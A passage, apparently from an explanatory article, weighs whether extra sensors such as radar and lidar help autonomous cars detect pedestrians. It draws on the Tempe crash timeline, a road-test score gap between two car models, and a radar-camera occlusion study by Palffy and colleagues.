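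The argument for using several sensors is that they fail for different reasons, and the Tempe crash partly supports it. Radar detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, while she became visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 s before. At around 44 mph, that difference is about 70 m of road. The comparison is rough because night video understates what was visible. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably farther than the recording suggests.

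But Tempe also supports Musk's objection. The radar categorised the woman as a vehicle, the lidar first categorised her as an unknown object, and the software that combined their data discarded her tracking history when the category changed. The extra sensors gave the system several more seconds to react, but the software did not use them. The 54-point gap between the CLA and the BYD, which both have cameras and radar, also suggests that how a manufacturer uses its sensors can matter more than which ones it installs.

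These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a sensor, because the cars also differ in their detectors, training data, thresholds and brakes. A fair test would run the same car through the same scenes with its radar on and off. Palffy and colleagues ran a similar test with people behind parked vehicles. Their occlusion-aware combination of radar and camera responded about a quarter of a second sooner than the camera alone. This is better evidence about partly hidden pedestrians than any of the road tests, although it comes from one research car at low speed. If a wall also hides the pedestrian from radar, the car still has to slow down, whatever sensors it has.
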